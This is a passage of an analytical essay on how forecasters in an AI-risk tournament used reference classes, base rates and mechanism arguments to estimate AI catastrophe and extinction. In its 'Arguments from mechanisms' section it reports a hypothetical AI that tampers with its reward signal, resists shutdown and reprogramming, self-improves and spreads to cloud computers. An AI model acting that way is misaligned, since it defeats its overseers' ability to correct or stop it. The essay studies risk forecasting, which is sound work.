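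A larger set of forecasts shows less of a pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance, and that the biggest misses had nothing obvious in common. If forecasters always underestimated AI, most of the misses should have been in the same direction. But some of the questions were about things like the number of new research papers, which is weak evidence of what AI can do.

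Team 341 looked at how forecasts had changed. Metaculus's date for AGI had moved about 15 years closer in a matter of months, which suggests that its forecasters had been too slow to react to earlier progress. The team's other example is weaker, because the predicted date moved only from 2061 to 2059. Surveys of AI researchers put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. The team described this as a timeline that had become eight years shorter, but six of those years were the time between the surveys.

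People who expected faster progress have mostly proved more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress up to mid-2025, though the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* describes some aggressive forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred.

This record is compatible with the history of failed AI predictions that supported low forecasts, though the two seem to conflict. People had predicted AGI too early and had also underestimated next year's test scores. Team 343 recorded the obvious explanation that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". If AI can master one test after another and still lack some general ability, both kinds of error could continue for a long time. A forecaster who thinks that enough narrow successes add up to general intelligence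 should give the recent record much more weight.

### Abilities that nobody programmed

Team 343 also compared two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic, although nobody had programmed it to. Some forecasters on the team thought GPT-3 had gained new abilities, not just improved on what GPT-2 could do. They expected larger models to keep gaining abilities until they reached general intelligence.

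If that is right, AGI could arrive with little warning. Team 336 worried that if quadrupling the size of a model could unexpectedly produce AGI, companies and society might not be prepared. But the precedent involved a much larger increase in size, as GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Simple arithmetic is also a long way from general intelligence. Team 343 itself cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialised. Team 336, by contrast, cited Gato, a single DeepMind system that could handle many different tasks.

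This evidence covered only one or two model generations, so it was closer to an anecdote than a reference class. Someone could build a proper reference class by listing abilities before each new model appeared, asking its developers which ones they expected it to have, and counting how often the results surprised them.

### Armies, supply chains and companies

A few passages concerned the people and institutions that would use AI. One forecaster on team 337 argued that armed forces tend to adopt new technologies and overrate their own abilities, and that they often fail to understand what they have adopted. The forecaster concluded that the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was rising, but gave no example of a technology that an army had misunderstood. The only concrete references were to the films *Terminator* and *WarGames*. The forecaster suspected that non-Western armed forces might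 not have taken the films' warnings seriously.

Forecasters could easily have found real false alarms to count. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Such cases would show that armed forces rely on systems that make dangerous mistakes, but also that none of these mistakes has yet started a nuclear war. The record would be less reassuring about a future in which AI decides how to respond, because people caught the past errors.

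This argument does not depend on AGI arriving by 2100. Team 340 pointed out that narrower AI could be dangerous in war, in work with pathogens, or in systems everyone relies on, such as energy and food supply.

Team 337 made a similar point about supplies, writing that Covid had shown AIs would need only "strong control over the logistics chain" to do major harm. The pandemic did show that a disturbance in a few places can cause shortages around the world. But those shortages came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity, and companies found other suppliers and routes. An AI trying to prolong shortages could interfere with such repairs, which a virus could not do, so the pandemic is poor evidence about how people would cope with a deliberate attack on supply chains.

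A forecaster on team 341 saw significant risk in large corporations developing AI because their main goal is to make money from it. One on team 337 wrote that people, nations and corporations have a powerful drive to profit in the short term and risk the lives of future generations. Another member of team 337 thought people would neglect a shared danger like AI because they already worry about car accidents and cancer.

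None of these passages mentions an industry, though companies in many industries have knowingly sold harmful products. Tobacco, among the deadliest of these products, kills roughly eight million people a year, or 40 million in five years, which is a twentieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. A reference class of harmful industries would support a high probability that AI companies will put other people at risk, but it contains nothing on the scale the tournament asked about. To forecast a catastrophe from it, a forecaster would have to argue that AI is more dangerous than any earlier product.

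### Ants and other species

People who worry about AI often compare its possible effect on humans with humans' effect on other animals. Humans have wiped out species by taking over their land and hunting the useful ones, usually without meaning to exterminate them, and a more capable AI might treat people the same way. The estimate this comparison supports depends on which species a forecaster counts.

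In the passages Hadshar quotes, this comparison hardly appears. The closest is a remark from team 337, made while arguing for lower forecasts, that AIs might be so superior that they would see people as "nothing more than ants". In the same passage, the team says it is unlikely that all AIs would have ill intent, and that AIs that took an interest in human affairs would probably want to control people, who could be a resource, rather than destroy them. Team 343's raccoons were also part of an argument for lower forecasts.

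Team 343 came close to the comparison again when it described an AI that cools the planet, making it unlivable for humans and "most other wildlife". But the team treated animals as victims alongside humans, not as a precedent for what could happen to humans. Teams may have discussed extinct species in passages that FRI did not publish, but nothing in the published record suggests that the comparison was important to anyone's forecast.

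### Arguments from mechanisms

Much of the case for high forecasts consisted of describing ways an AI could come to kill people and considering whether each step was plausible, without using past events.

Self-improvement was the most common of these arguments. Team 336 explained that once an AI is about as good at AI research as people are, it could redesign itself to be more intelligent, and the improved version could do so again. Team 343 added that an AGI could spread to existing cloud computers or find algorithms that get more intelligence from the same hardware. The teams cited no historical precedent for these possibilities, and their reasoning doesn't require one.

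According to team 341, its AI expert argued that an AI might resist being switched off. Developers train an AI to obtain a reward, and at some point it can get more reward by tampering with the signal than by doing its task. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, and the AI would predict this. It could protect its reward only by stopping them, which the expert thought would probably be catastrophic for humanity. The team also argued that such an AI would seek ever more computing power to increase its reward, and could end up converting all available matter into computers.

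Other passages described how AI might kill people. Team 336 said many of its forecasters mentioned a super pathogen that an AI might release by accident or on purpose. Team 341 suggested self-replicating nanobots, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who later played down the danger. Team 342 thought rival AGIs might wipe people out as a side effect of fighting one another.

Teams also recorded objections to these mechanisms. Team 343 pointed out that intelligence is not the same as knowledge, and that making a new pathogen would take many laboratory experiments. It doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design, build and deploy a weapon that killed a tenth of humanity, especially without help from its intended victims. It had similar doubts about nanomachines, which an AI might be able to design but would still have to manufacture in huge numbers.

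A forecaster who relies on the outside view may ask how often detailed stories about new dangers have come true, and will want a good reason to move far from a low base rate. One who relies on the inside view will reply that the first disaster of any kind has no precedent, so the empty record was to be expected whether or not AI is dangerous. Looking for more past cases will not settle this disagreement, because the inside-view forecaster already accepts that there are none. The two would do better to discuss the steps of the mechanism and look for ones they can test.

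The atomic bomb shows that an argument from mechanism can be right. In the 1930s, physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might make it possible for a single bomb to destroy a city, which no bomb had ever done. But they could test the steps in the argument, and in 1942 they produced a controlled chain reaction in Chicago, three years before the first bomb. Participants in 2022 had much less experimental evidence about whether an AI would resist being shut down or could rapidly improve itself. It was reasonable to take these mechanisms seriously and to disagree by a large factor about how likely they were.

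### Earlier published estimates

A forecaster who found no suitable base rate could start from someone else's probability. The best-known estimate came from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Ord counts any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive.

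Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, reached 5% by 2070 for the same broad outcome. Carlsmith's method shows how someone can turn a mechanism into a number. The first four steps, as Hadshar lists them, each have a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

- Developers become able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation, at an affordable cost (65%).
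- They have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive (40%).
- Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause damage of, say, more than a trillion dollars (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. Further steps, about whether people would permanently lose control, lowered the estimate to 5%. Hadshar's post compares the 14% with the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe, but an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without killing close to 800 million people.

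A participant who commented on the post suspected that this method tends to produce answers near 5% whatever the subject. People find it hard to imagine each step properly, so they may give each one a probability near 50%. Someone who puts 60% on each of six steps, for example, gets 4.7%. The participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers. If so, several forecasts that looked independent had the same structure, and any mistake in that structure would affect them all.

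Other published estimates varied more widely, so a forecaster who starts from one has to choose which to use. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%. The Metaculus forecast was 1.9% for an AI disaster that killed more than 95% of people. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for the same period.

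### The anchoring objection

The tournament's question documents included some of these numbers. One commenter on Hadshar's post counted seven earlier forecasts and surveys of AI risk. Four gave exactly 5%, and the others gave 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The commenter doubted that the AI experts' median was similar by coincidence, and suggested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

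The superforecasters received the same documents, but their median for extinction was 0.38%. The commenter's explanation was that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors and noticed that most of the estimates came from people in effective altruism, who might share the same biases. This could be true, but the tournament has no comparison group that forecast without seeing the list. Another commenter offered the simpler explanation that the experts belonged to much the same community as the people behind the earlier estimates and would have agreed with them anyway. The large share of experts who had attended effective altruism meetups fits that explanation well.

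Anchoring may also have kept some forecasts down. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction by AI at 22%, thought many others saw Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" position and did not want to look "even crazier" by going higher. If that is right, the most worried participants would have given higher forecasts without those figures.

FRI's survey of the public shows how large such effects can be. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI first showed people ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1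 in 30 million.

FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the survey cannot show which mattered more. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, which makes 2% feel like a way of saying "very unlikely". The examples contain no information about AI, but they may also have worked as anchors, making people who had just read them feel that an answer should be in the millions.

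Speaking personally, the FRI employee who thought tournament participants less susceptible than the public gave two sensible reasons: most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. But the reader who had raised the problem replied that participants could be less susceptible and still be strongly affected, since the effect on the public was a factor of about a million. If asking in odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand, both groups would have been far less susceptible than the public, yet their medians would have been almost the same, at 0.00038% and 0.0003%.

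## What probability does each comparison imply?

A forecaster could use past cases to work out a probability for several of the comparisons in the team rationales. The calculations below are illustrations, and the published record does not show any participant making them.

### The chance of something that has never happened

The base rate of human extinction is always zero, which is a bad forecast because things can happen for the first time. Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a prior, a belief about the rate before counting any cases, and updating it as they count.

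A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also called the Jeffreys prior. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary case to the record and counting it as half a disaster. If a forecaster then finds n real cases, k of which ended in disaster, the estimated chance of disaster in the next case is:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

For an event that has never happened, k is zero and the estimate is 0.5 / (n + 1). This is 50% with no cases, 25% after one harmless case, 5% after nine and 0.5% after 99, but it never reaches zero.

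### Threatening inventions

Suppose a forecaster compares AI with past inventions that a reasonable person might once have expected to end humanity, such as nuclear weapons. None did. The formula gives 0.5/8, or 6.25%, if the forecaster counts seven such inventions, and 0.5/81, or about 0.62%, if the forecaster counts 80. Both lists could describe the same history, since one person may count genetic engineering as a single invention and another may count each technique separately.

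The formula can also be used in reverse to find how many harmless inventions would justify a particular forecast. The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 corresponds to about 16 inventions, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 131. Their medians for AI catastrophe, 12% and 2.13%, correspond to about 3 and 22. Two people could therefore agree on the historical facts and still make forecasts this far apart because they disagreed about how many inventions to count.

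A short list is also weak evidence. If every threatening invention had a 3% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have an 81% chance of surviving seven of them. If each had a 0.38% chance, humanity's chance of surviving all seven would be 97%. Surviving seven inventions therefore barely helps in choosing between the two forecasts. Surviving 80 would help more, because the probabilities would then be 9% and 74%. But a list of 80 probably includes many inventions that were never very dangerous, and surviving those is poor evidence about AI.

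The prior can matter even more than the list, because when no invention on the list has ended humanity, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely gives 1/(n + 2), which is 11% for seven inventions and 1.2% for 80, nearly double the earlier figures. Someone who started with a 1% chance that such an invention would end humanity, and gave that estimate the weight of a single case, would get 0.125% and 0.012%.

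### Three hundred thousand years of survival

Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and 78 years remained between the tournament and 2100. Humanity has therefore survived about 3,846 periods of that length. The formula gives 0.5/3,847, or about 0.013%, as the chance of extinction in the next one. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the estimate to 0.002%. Both groups' median forecast for extinction from causes outside human control was about 0.004%, between these two figures.

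Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the same kind of record to set limits on the risk. They calculated which annual extinction rates would have made 200,000 years of human survival, a cautious figure, very unlikely. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. Over 78 years, these limits correspond to extinction probabilities of 0.56% and 0.09%.

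A species has to survive long enough to develop science before it can study its own record, so a long record might be partly luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, in which science can emerge at any time, correcting for the bias raised the limits by less than a factor of two. The record lost most of its value as evidence only when they assumed that early science was almost impossible. They thought that assumption implausible. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

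However, the calculation applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. AGI did not exist in any of those 300,000 years, so humanity's survival through them does not show whether people could survive AGI. For AGI, n is zero and the formula gives its starting value of 50%.

Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years by 2022, about as long as the time left until 2100. Counting that as one period without extinction gives a 25% probability of extinction in the next. A single case hardly moves the prior, so this is not a sensible forecast of extinction by nuclear war. The 25% figure is nearly 2,000 times the 0.013% that the same formula gives when applied to the whole of human history.

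Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how quickly a new danger could exceed the natural rate of extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural annual risk.

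Even natural dangers may have become worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a research review, repeats a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that humanity's record of survival does not reflect the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or global food supplies. The review concludes that for dangers without precedent, researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

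### Disasters that killed a tenth of humanity

For AI catastrophe, a forecaster could use the rarity of mass death. The record holds zero, one or two cases, depending on how the forecaster treats the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Dividing history into 78-year periods and applying the formula gives these chances of at least one such disaster, from any cause, by 2100:

| Length of record | No past cases | One past case | Two past cases |
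|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3.6% | 10.9% | 18.1% |
| 2,000 years | 1.9% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| 5,000 years | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

The superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe and the experts' 12% are both well within the table's range. Using a longer historical record gives lower probabilities, but only if the forecaster trusts that record, and estimates of the world's population 4,000 years ago are too uncertain to show whether a plague killed a tenth of it.

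These figures cover every cause, so AI should account for only part of each one, unless it is a new kind of danger whose risk should be added to them.

### A survey of reference classes

The most thorough attempt to calculate such numbers is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), a survey by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff that came after the tournament. It identifies sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble. For each set, it estimates how often the events led to extinction or serious failure, how much of the available resources the newcomer took over, or both.

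Freitas-Groff then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to those that seemed more informative. The arrival of newly dominant species received the most weight, followed by other dangers that people have said could cause human extinction. These are the figures for extinction in the first fifty years after someone builds superhuman AGI:

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
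|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Newly dominant species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Current AI systems | 0 | 0.52% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

(The survey's own table gives 0.10% as the highest estimate for current AI systems, but that is the ten-year figure. The same annual rate comes to 0.52% over fifty years.)

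The probabilities for inventions come from the zero-occurrence formula. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked those for which one could tell a story about extinction. Counting each separately gave about 81, and grouping them into categories gave nine. A third method, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks, gave about seven. Freitas-Groff thought the resulting probabilities were probably too high, because the prior starts at 50% and ignores humanity's long survival.

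The known extinction risks, which include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, have a tiny chance of causing extinction over fifty years, partly because such events are rare. When one occurs, the average chance of extinction is about 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year average. Freitas-Groff suggests that the chance per event is the better guide if most of the danger from AGI comes soon after its invention.

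The estimates for current AI systems start from a database of incidents in which AI harmed people. Very few of these incidents involved deaths, so estimating the chance of eight billion deaths requires extrapolating far beyond the data. A bell curve gives a chance of zero, while a Pareto distribution, which makes extreme events less rare, gives an annual chance between about 0.002% and 0.01%. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considered this class uninformative about extinction.

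For consumer products, the implied probability depends on what counts as the equivalent of an extinction. Manufacturers or regulators eventually recall about 58% of car models in the United States for some defect, and about 8% for one that could kill. The chance that a defect kills a particular car's owner is about 1 in 27 million. A forecaster who thinks any serious flaw in a superhuman AI would be fatal could use the 58% figure, while one who expects people to survive most flaws would want a figure closer to 1 in 27 million.

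### Which species count

The comparison with newly dominant species had the widest range of probabilities, and much of that range comes from the extinction of megafauna, very large animals such as mammoths. About half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. If AGI is to humans as humans were to megafauna, this suggests a 50% chance of human extinction.

But humans may not be the only relevant newcomer. Other great apes are also intelligent, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions they had caused. Averaging the human figure over the eight living species of great ape, including humans, gives 6.25%, and averaging it over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Widening the class from humans to all primates therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 450, even though the extinctions counted are the same.

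The estimate also depends on which victims are counted. Counting genera (groups of related species) raises the human figure from 50% to 67%. Counting all mammals and projecting their losses over the next century lowers it to 16%. Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new herbivores did not raise it.

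It would be odd to treat all these choices as equally good, and some people have reasons to prefer one. Someone who expects AGI to be far more capable than people will see humans as the right precedent, because no other ape came close to dominating the planet. Someone who thinks intelligence alone seldom makes a species dangerous will want to include the apes that did no harm. So the choice of reference class depends on a theory of what makes AI dangerous, which is an inside-view question.

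The appropriate figure may also depend on how suddenly AI arrives. According to Freitas-Groff, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer, the losses were 11% to 26%. A forecaster who expects AGI to appear abruptly could reasonably use the higher figures.

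These extinctions also took thousands of years. To get a fifty-year figure, Freitas-Groff had to decide how fast an AGI would act. If it acted no faster than a biological species, the estimates based on humans would fall to about zero. If its pace depended on the amount of computation instead, it could do as much damage in fifty years as humans did over those thousands of years. The published averages combine both assumptions.

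In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared as a closer precedent. They competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and land. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one species out of about 18, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which would be between 5% and 6%. The survey leaves the figure out because the causes are so uncertain. Climate change may explain most of the extinctions, and some of the other species interbred with ours.

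### How to average them

A forecaster who cannot choose between these numbers may want to average them. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 19%. Freitas-Groff also used a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three odds, which gives a probability of about 4%.

Very small estimates affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Replacing the 0.11% with one in a million would hardly change the arithmetic mean, but it would lower the geometric mean to about 0.4%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate. The arithmetic mean makes more sense for someone who thinks one of the classes is right but is unsure which, because even a one-in-three chance that the mammoths are the right precedent implies a risk of at least 17%. The geometric mean suits someone who sees each estimate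 as a noisy guess at the same number.

Across all the reference classes, the arithmetic mean probability of extinction was about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. These means differ by a factor of more than 100, while the forecasts of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight.

### Extinction or control

Freitas-Groff's figures are much higher for AI taking control of resources that people would otherwise have, ranging from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%. Some of the evidence comes from the same reference classes. For example, humans have driven a minority of mammal species to extinction but use about half of the world's land. No invention has wiped out humanity, but a few, such as writing, have transformed it, so k is no longer zero and the estimate depends less on the prior.

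Another reference class treats governments and companies as a kind of superhuman intelligence, since they combine the work of many minds. Government spending is about 44% of the US economy. The comparison is loose, because governments consist of people and spend much of their money on people.

When a commenter asked whether control meant that people would lose their freedom, Freitas-Groff explained that the 5% to 60% was an estimate of how much of civilisation's future value would depend on what AI systems do. People could keep their freedom under this kind of control, and might still be telling those systems what to do.

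### Where the two medians fall

Freitas-Groff concluded that reference classes support a chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both well inside that range and between the survey's two overall averages.

The comparison is inexact because the survey assumes that superhuman AGI exists, while the tournament's forecasters had to allow for it not existing. The postmortem survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Both figures are also inside the range, although 6% is above the higher average.

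Freitas-Groff meant the numbers as a starting point, and said in the comments that their final estimates were higher. One reader thought even the starting point was misleading, because an AGI could threaten all life on Earth in ways that no animal or invention has. A forecaster who accepts that objection can go above 1 in 6, but the survey offers little support for doing so. The main exceptions are the figures that treat humans as the only precedent and the one that treats every car recall as an extinction.

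## How closely did the comparisons track the forecasts?

If people disagreed about AI because they chose different reference classes, participants who relied on the same comparisons should have given similar probabilities. We can't test this directly because FRI's published summaries record arguments by team and don't match them to each person's probabilities. But the gap between the groups varied a lot from question to question, which gives some indirect evidence.

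### Questions with and without a historical record

Superforecasters and experts agreed most where past events suggested an obvious number. The World Health Organization declared seven international health emergencies between 2009 and 2022, about one every two years, and Astral Codex Ten reports that both groups mostly extended that rate. They also largely agreed about global warming, which scientists had already modelled in detail. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they started to disagree only about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI disaster.

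Several of the medians for 2100 fit this pattern. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of people | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
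| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez that the groups' agreement about asteroids and other natural causes counted against this. That question was also about 2100, so a distant deadline does not by itself make the groups disagree.

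Engineered pandemics fit the pattern less well. No engineered pathogen has killed 1% of humanity, so if the pattern held, the groups would have differed much more on engineered pandemics than on natural ones. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post on the tournament's biological questions, the experts' forecasts were more than twice the superforecasters' for both kinds of pathogen, and the gap was only slightly larger for engineered ones. Participants may have started from the record of natural pandemics when forecasting engineered ones, whereas AI has no such close comparison with a long record.

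The forecasts about nuclear war are a bigger problem for the idea that AI comparisons explain the gap between the groups. Measured as a ratio, the groups were almost as far apart on extinction from nuclear war as on extinction from AI, and failed predictions of AGI and the growth of computing power cannot explain a disagreement about nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute said the groups were closest on nuclear war, but it was measuring the difference in percentage points.

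The nuclear experts and the AI experts had different histories to draw on, yet both groups gave forecasts between seven and eight times as high as the superforecasters'. This may be partly because people who choose to study a danger are probably more worried about it than most from the start.

The two groups seem to have disagreed less about which danger was most likely to end humanity than about how likely any of them was to do so. Both thought extinction from AI was a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Hadshar reports that both groups also gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

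### Forecasts of different dangers rose together

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' forecasts were highly correlated across topics. People who gave high probabilities for AI risk tended to do the same for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

If comparisons about AI alone had determined people's AI forecasts, there would have been little reason for those forecasts to rise and fall with forecasts of other dangers, as they did. Kurzweil's failed predictions might lower a forecast of AI catastrophe, and faster computer chips might raise it, but neither is a reason to change a forecast of pandemics or nuclear war.

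Karger suggested to Rodriguez that people have an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, which could connect their views of different risks. Someone who thinks governments react slowly and cooperate badly has a reason to worry about every danger that requires governments to act. But Karger added that the results could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some participants were too pessimistic or too optimistic about everything.

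Temperament may matter too. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested giving participants personality tests and predicted that those worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and expect bad outcomes. FRI did not report giving such a test, so this is a guess.

The correlation could also come from AI itself. If AI helps people make pathogens or makes nuclear war more likely, a person who expects rapid AI progress should raise all three forecasts. Karger also mentioned this explanation, and several teams discussed both dangers. Asteroid forecasts could help test this explanation, because AI would hardly affect asteroid impacts. If participants who were worried about AI also gave higher forecasts for impacts, a general outlook or a habit of writing larger numbers would be the more likely explanation.

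A person's outlook may also determine which comparisons seem apt. Karger wondered whether participants who worried about AI also thought the world had come close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. One person may see the Cuban Missile Crisis as a disaster avoided by luck, while another sees it as evidence that leaders back down before it is too late, and they would draw opposite lessons about AI from it. Their comparisons would then differ as much as their forecasts, but changing the comparison might not change the forecast.

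### Which part of the forecast they disagreed about

A forecast of AI extinction combines judgments about whether powerful AI will arrive by the forecast's deadline, whether it will kill a large part of humanity, and whether anyone will survive. Each historical comparison bears on some of these judgments more than others, so identifying the judgments on which the groups differed helps show which comparisons could have affected their forecasts.

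Different views about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe explain little of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts, because most of it was already present in their forecasts of catastrophe. If the superforecasters had kept their forecast of catastrophe but adopted the experts' ratio of one extinction for every four catastrophes, their median for extinction would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.53%. The experts' median would still have been 5.6 times as high.

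The arrival of powerful AI is harder to isolate, because the tournament itself had no questions that told participants to assume it. FRI asked such questions afterwards, in the postmortem survey. Some assumed that AGI, in the survey's sense of AI that could replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Others assumed "transformative AI" by 2070, which FRI defined as a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar gives these medians:

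| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row is lower than the tournament's headline medians because it includes only people who also answered the survey, 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts. The other rows include 23 AI experts. In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, FRI says the superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI. But the 0.38% is the median for all superforecasters, while the 1% covers only those who answered the survey. Within that smaller group, the median rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%.

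The survey's medians for the chance of AGI by 2070 were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. Multiplying each group's probability of AGI by its probability of extinction given AGI produces:

- **Superforecasters:** 13% × 1% = 0.13%
- **AI experts:** 20% × 6% = 1.2%

The second figure is about nine times the first, close to the actual ratio of 8.9. The groups' estimates of whether AGI would arrive differ by a factor of 1.5, and their estimates of the danger afterwards differ by a factor of 6. If each doubling counts equally, disagreement about whether AGI would arrive accounts for about a fifth of the gap, and disagreement about how dangerous it would be accounts for the rest.

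That split is rough, because medians do not multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Imagine three forecasters:

| Forecaster | AGI arrives | Extinction if it does | Extinction through AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Eli | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Farah | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **2%** | **0.1%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 1%, ten times the true median in the last column, so the close match in the real figures could be partly luck. The products also leave out extinction caused by less capable AI or by AGI that arrives after 2070, which may be why they are lower than the forecasts of 0.225% and 2%.

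FRI also worded the questions differently. In the tournament, it asked about extinction caused by AI, but in the survey it told participants to assume AGI and then asked for the probability of human extinction from any cause. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields, the same as the survey's medians for extinction given AGI. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from participants including other causes. On either reading, the experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI.

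The record of failed AI predictions is mainly a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. The groups disagreed only modestly about that, which limits how much of the gap between their forecasts the record can explain. Comparisons that bear on what AGI would do, such as harmless inventions or newly dominant species, could explain more of the gap, but only if they led people who already assumed that AGI existed to very different conclusions about danger.

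The forecasts for 2200 suggest that the groups also disagreed about how soon the danger would come. Under the AGI assumption, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median, from 1% to 3%, but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Superforecasters seem to have expected most of the risk after 2100, while experts expected most of it before then. That would make sense if superforecasters were thinking of technologies that took decades to change the world, and experts were imagining AI quickly gaining an advantage over people. The survey had no question about which comparisons forecasters had in mind, so this link is only suggestive.

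It is odd that the experts' median forecast fell from 6% to 3% under the growth definition, because an economy that grows by 15% in a year would be strong evidence that AI had become extremely powerful. Perhaps they thought that a world with such growth had probably kept AI under control long enough to benefit from it. With only 23 answers, the median is the twelfth, so a few people choosing a different round number could also move it from 6% to 3%. The drop in the ratio from 6 to 3 is therefore weak evidence that the definition of powerful AI explains half the gap.

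### AI progress by 2030

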